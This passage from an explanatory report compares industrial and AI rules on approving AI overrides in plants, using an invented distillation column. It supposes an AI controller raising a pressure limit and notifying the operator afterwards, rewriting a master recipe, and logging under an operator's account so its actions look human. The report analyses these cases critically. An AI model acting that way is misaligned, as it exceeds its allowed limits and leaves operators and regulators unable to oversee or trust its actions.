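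| Rule | Approval beforehand | Record or report afterwards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119 | Yes, for a change to equipment, technology or procedures | Updated procedures; investigation of serious incidents | In force |
| US nuclear power, 10 CFR 50.54 and 50.72 | Yes, by a senior operator or someone above them | Prompt notice to the regulator | In force |
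| US medicines, 21 CFR 211.100 | For a change to a procedure, but not for a deviation from it | Every deviation recorded and justified | In force |
| EU medicines, good manufacturing practice | Written approval of a deviation, with no stated deadline | Significant deviations recorded and investigated | In force |
| EU AI Act | Not for individual industrial actions | Logs kept for at least six months; serious incidents reported | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
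| EU Machinery Regulation | None, but hazardous changes to settings are banned | Some data kept for one year, some for five | Starts in January 2027 |
| Guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and partners | Advised for active control by AI | Logs that identify the AI separately | Voluntary |

### Approving the change instead of the occasion

OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, applies its process-safety rule to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals, for example 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid. Employers there must have a written procedure for "management of change". Before anyone changes the equipment, technology or operating procedures, the employer must consider:

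- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes the operating procedures will need
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it.

On the invented distillation column, the standing permission for feed cuts alters an operating procedure, so it would have to go through this process before the supervisory system first used it. The conditions, time limit and signatures in the signed document already cover most of the list. OSHA also requires employers to inform and train the affected operators before the changed part of the process starts up, so the plant would have a legal problem as well as a practical one if a night operator had never read the permission.

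Once the permission is in place, each feed cut follows an approved procedure and needs no further approval under this rule. But no document allows the system to raise the pressure limit. If the software raised the limit to 1.25 bar and notified the operator a minute later, the employer would have changed an operating limit without considering any of the five points. A later report could not correct this, because the employer has to consider those points before the change.

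The rule treats deviations from a limit separately, requiring operating procedures to list their consequences and the steps that correct them. This provision covers a pressure that drifts up to 1.14 bar while the limit stays at 1.12, but not software that moves the limit, so it would not support a plant's argument that the higher limit was a brief deviation. A short feed cut without a standing permission is harder to classify, because the rule sets no minimum duration for a change. In a non-mandatory appendix, OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused catastrophes and recommends setting and monitoring a time limit so that they do not become permanent.

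The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification. A new pump of the same type qualifies easily. A new version of an AI model could qualify only if the plant had written a specification that engineers can test the model against. Luo and colleagues tested their retrained cooling controller against a few dozen known relationships, which would be a start on such a specification. Without one, each daily retraining would arguably count as a change under the rule.

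The procedure is designed for changes that a person proposes and others have time to study. It has no exception for emergencies. If an override must happen within four minutes, the plant can either approve that class of override in advance or forbid it.

### Breaking a nuclear licence in an emergency

American nuclear rules come closest to the subject, because they state when a plant may depart from its own licence. Section 50.54(x) of the federal regulations, as published online in the government's eCFR, allows a plant to depart from a licence condition or technical specification (a binding operating limit) only in an emergency. The action must be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection can be immediately apparent.

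Section 50.54(y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the action before anyone takes it. *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a notice from the nuclear regulator (NRC), explains that a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may give this approval. The plant must notify the regulator afterwards. Section 50.72 has long required plants to report a departure from technical specifications under this rule within one hour.

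Requiring approval for something so urgent works partly because another nuclear rule requires a senior operator to be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. A chemical plant that copied the approval rule without the staffing rule would still have nobody free to give approval while its only operator was on the phone to the pump crew.

Neither of the column's overrides would pass the nuclear test, because going to standby is permitted, protects people at least as well, and is known to everyone in the control room. The supervisory system avoids standby only to prevent lost production. If the standby sequence itself had failed, cutting the feed to 40% might qualify. Raising the pressure limit would still be hard to defend, since it moves the column towards the trip.

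The NRC handles needless shutdowns separately. Its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes cases in which obeying a limit would force a power reduction or shutdown "without a corresponding health and safety benefit". The NRC may then choose not to enforce the limit. This is much closer to the column's situation. A senior operator can approve a departure that protects the public, but the plant needs the NRC's agreement for one that mainly keeps it running.

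A chemical company could use the same division. The shift supervisor might approve overrides that move the column towards a safe state, while someone outside the production department would have to approve those that maintain output by reducing the safety margin. The second approval would rarely arrive within four minutes, so the column would usually go to standby unless the company had decided on such overrides in advance.

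Newer rules, written for a wider range of reactor designs, also require human approval. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, in its July 2026 text, repeats the emergency test almost word for word. At plants whose safety does not depend on operators stepping in, a "generally licensed reactor operator" may give the approval, but it must still come before the action.

The same section allows a reactor to adjust its output to follow grid demand if an automated control system, a protection system with cautious setpoints or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation. Software may therefore refuse an unsafe demand without a person's approval, but it needs that approval to leave the licence limits. The refusal is not an override, because it follows set limits.

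The emergency rules do not specify who or what must carry out the departure, so an AI system could propose an action and execute it once a senior operator agreed. It could not approve the action itself, because it cannot hold a senior operator's licence. Standing permission would probably not satisfy the rules either, because someone has to judge at the time whether there is an emergency and whether any permitted action is apparent.

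### Deviations in medicine factories

In the United States, 21 CFR 211.100 requires a drug manufacturer's relevant departments and quality control unit to approve written production procedures and any changes to them. Staff must follow the procedures and document their work as they do it. Any deviation "shall be recorded and justified", but the rule does not require anyone to approve it first.

Approval comes later, under section 211.192, which says the quality control unit must review and approve a batch's production records before the manufacturer releases the batch. The factory can wait for this approval because the medicine harms nobody while it is stored in a warehouse.

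Suppose the column's product went into a medicine, and its written procedure set the minimum feed at 60%. (The rule covers finished medicines, so a real column would more often come under the separate rules for ingredients.) The supervisory system could cut the feed to 40% and record the change, and a person could justify it the next morning. The quality unit would then test the product before releasing it. Raising the pressure limit could go through the same process if the written procedure included that limit. But holding the batch would not protect the crew beside a column with less margin below its trip, so the drug rule is a poor model for any override whose harm would happen at the plant.

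The wording doesn't specify whether a person or a machine deviated. Section 211.68, however, requires controls over computer systems so that only "authorized personnel" change the master production records. An AI system that departs from the recipe once has caused a deviation, but if it rewrites the master recipe to make that departure standard, it has made a change that the rule reserves for people.

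The European guide to good manufacturing practice goes further than the American rule. Under the guide, manufacturers should avoid deviations as far as possible and have a competent person approve in writing any that occur, involving the quality control department where appropriate. The guide does not specify when this approval must be given, but the phrase "If a deviation occurs" suggests that it may come afterward, which makes sense when the batch is in quarantine. A company that wants its operators to get approval before deviating must require this in its own procedures.

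Draft Annex 22 would add rules on AI to the European guide. The European Commission consulted on it from July to October 2025. In tasks that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude language models from those tasks but allow them in less critical work if a qualified person remained responsible for checking that their outputs were suitable.

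The draft's conditions for critical tasks would rule out both Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, which they retrained every day, and the language models in the simulated chemical plants. A learned controller with frozen settings might meet them. The draft is not binding, but unlike most of the rules discussed here, it would restrict which kinds of system may act, before the question of who approves their actions arises.

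### Who counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight and logging only for high-risk systems. An industrial controller can become high-risk in two ways, one of which is serving as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller at a waterworks could qualify this way, but one at an ordinary chemical plant would not.

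An AI system can also be high-risk through product law. *CHAPTER III*, a guide to this part of the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman, sets out two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. These laws include the one on pressure equipment, so AI that protects a pressure vessel could be high-risk even in a plant that does not supply water to the public.

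Both ways depend on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined in July. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation or automation do not count. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety does count, whatever its supplier calls it. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law firm White & Case expects the change to take some operational systems out of the high-risk category.

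Suppose a supplier sells the column's supervisory system, which can raise the pressure limit, purely to save steam and increase output. The supplier could say that the system's failure endangers nobody, because the separate trip at 1.35 bar still works. An inspector could reply that a needless increase more than halves the time before the trip, and that trips sometimes fail. The new definition does not settle which of them is right. If the supplier instead advertised the system as a way to keep the column safe during a cooling failure, it would be hard to deny that the system had a safety function.

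The July amendment also changed when the main duties for high-risk systems take effect. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product law. Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Further units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which might include a town's own waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they would otherwise be exempt.

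Suppliers may therefore want to install a first unit before the deadline. It is less clear what counts as a significant change to a system that learns. If retraining alone does not count, a plant could spend years running a controller that has little in common with the one it first installed.

### What the Act requires people to be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in the wording given by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, lists what the overseer must be able to do. They must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. (The Act also speaks of a person who "overrides" the system's output, which is the opposite of an override as defined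 here.)

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 14* mentions a mandatory human check before a decision takes effect only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must verify the result. Lawmakers evidently chose not to require prior approval for industry. For everything else, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

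If the Act applied to the column, a feed cut under the standing permission should satisfy Article 14, because the operator can reverse it at any time. Raising the pressure limit and reporting it later is more doubtful, because the operator does not have time to judge the change while it can still be reversed without stopping production. The operator can always stop the system and put the column on standby, which is a halt in a safe state. A stop button alone is hard to call effective oversight, though a supplier could argue that it is enough. The Act also requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

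Article 26 adds duties for the plant, which the Act calls the deployer. The plant must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A plant can easily neglect to give them that authority, as the operators' phone calls at Yokkaichi showed.

The Act's record-keeping requirements are firmer, though narrower than an investigator would like. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system. Article 19 requires the supplier, and Article 26 the plant, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

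Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires biometric identification systems to log who verified each result, but it has no matching requirement for industrial systems. A plant could meet the minimum logging requirements and still have no record that the operator approved the column's third feed cut (approval 731). The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short if the next maintenance shutdown is a year away.

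The Act requires reports to the authorities even less often, only for serious incidents such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. It would not require a report of a feed cut that worked, or of a needless one that did no harm.

### Machines that may not change their own limits

In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime because the Act overlapped with the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's provisions on oversight, logging, quality management and incident reports. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

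The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26. Unless the Commission adds something similar, the duty to give overseers enough training and authority may not apply to companies that use AI in machinery. This matters because the Machinery Regulation mainly regulates manufacturers, who do not decide how those companies staff their operations.

Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy that tracked a correction to the original date. It covers equipment with driven moving parts, so on the column it would apply to a pump or compressor but not to the vessel. Its safety requirements are still a useful test.

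The European Union bans certain changes to control systems for which other regulators ask for approval. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment completed before the machine leaves the factory. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. If this rule covered the column's supervisory system, an operator could not approve a higher pressure limit that could be hazardous. The system could cut the feed without approval if the manufacturer had established that doing so was safe.

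Machines whose behaviour evolves must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Where relevant, such a machine must also communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them to operators. This resembles the announcement at the start of a veto window, except that the machine need not give operators time to object before it acts.

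If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Both records serve only to let the manufacturer show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. A supervisory system that only optimises production would have no safety decisions to record, so its feed cuts could go unlogged.

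The Regulation's rules on human supervision apply only to autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck that carries drums across the site. Where the rules require a supervisory function, the truck must not be able to operate while that function is switched off. It must alert the supervisor to existing and imminent dangerous situations. The supervisor may only stop or start the truck remotely or move it to a safe position, and must have a direct or indirect view of the area to do so. They therefore cannot use the function to approve a risky manoeuvre.

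### Advice from the security agencies, and Chinese work on standards

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies published the only guidance covered here that was written specifically for AI in industrial control. They advise plants to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", citing safety and latency. Involving a person usually makes a decision slower, so latency is a better reason for keeping slow AI models out of fast control loops altogether than for adding a person.

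The agencies also warn that when AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where an AI system is actively updating control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state as triggers for bringing in a person. The column's engineers could let the system cut the feed alone while the pressure is below 1.08 bar and both pressure gauges agree, and require approval otherwise. A narrow standing permission like this is compatible with the advice, because "limit" does not mean "forbid". For AI that only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting those recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process, which suits a proposal to replace a pump better than a request with a four-minute deadline.

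The agencies are stricter about language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. A strict reading rules out a language model that decides by itself to raise the column's pressure limit. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a feed cut, which is a production decision until the cooling fails and a safety decision after that. The agencies also want plants to have a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds for leaving AI control when the AI's performance drops.

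Under the guidance, plants should record the AI's inputs and outputs and log the AI under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. None of the older rules requires this separation, probably because their drafters assumed that the person at the controls had made the decision. If the column's supervisory system logged in under the operator's account, its feed cuts would look like human decisions. An investigator might then conclude that the operator had departed from the procedure, even though the operator had not been consulted.

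The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies state that it overrides no existing legal duty. A plant that follows it can still violate OSHA's rule, for instance if an operator approves a new pressure limit before the required review. The agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing.

Chinese work on industrial AI agents, at least in public, focuses instead on how agents work together and how to test their reliability. A conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December 2026 included a forum on both subjects, according to *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Standards on these subjects could help a plant estimate how often an agent will propose a bad override. They would not determine who may approve an override, because an agent can pass every reliability test and still lack the authority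 to exceed its limits.
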